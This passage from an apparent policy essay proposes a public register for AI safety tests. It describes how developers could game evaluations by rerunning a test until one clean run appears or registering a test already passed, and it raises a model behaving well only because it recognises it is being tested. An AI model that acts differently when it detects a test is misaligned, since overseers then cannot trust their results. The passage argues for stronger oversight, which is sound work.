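Such a register would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by recording, before the tests, what OpenAI's threshold meant. It would also make failures harder to hide, because readers would know that a test was due. Developers often change their safety frameworks without announcing it, but the register would keep the old version of any entry that changed, so readers could compare the two.

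Repeated testing is the hardest problem to solve with a register alone. A drug company can't easily run a trial in secret, because it needs patients, doctors and usually an ethics committee. A developer can repeat an AI test overnight without anyone outside noticing. If the model's true rate were 1%, a developer that ran the 300-attempt test 14 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one clean run. It could also try several tests privately, then register one the model had already passed.

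An evaluator could count the runs if it had access to the developer's computing logs, and it could stop the developer from practising by writing the tasks itself and keeping them secret until the test. It would also need records of the model's ordinary use to find out whether the model was behaving well only because it recognised the test. Under OpenAI's pilot, evaluators would need the company's agreement to see the logs or the records.
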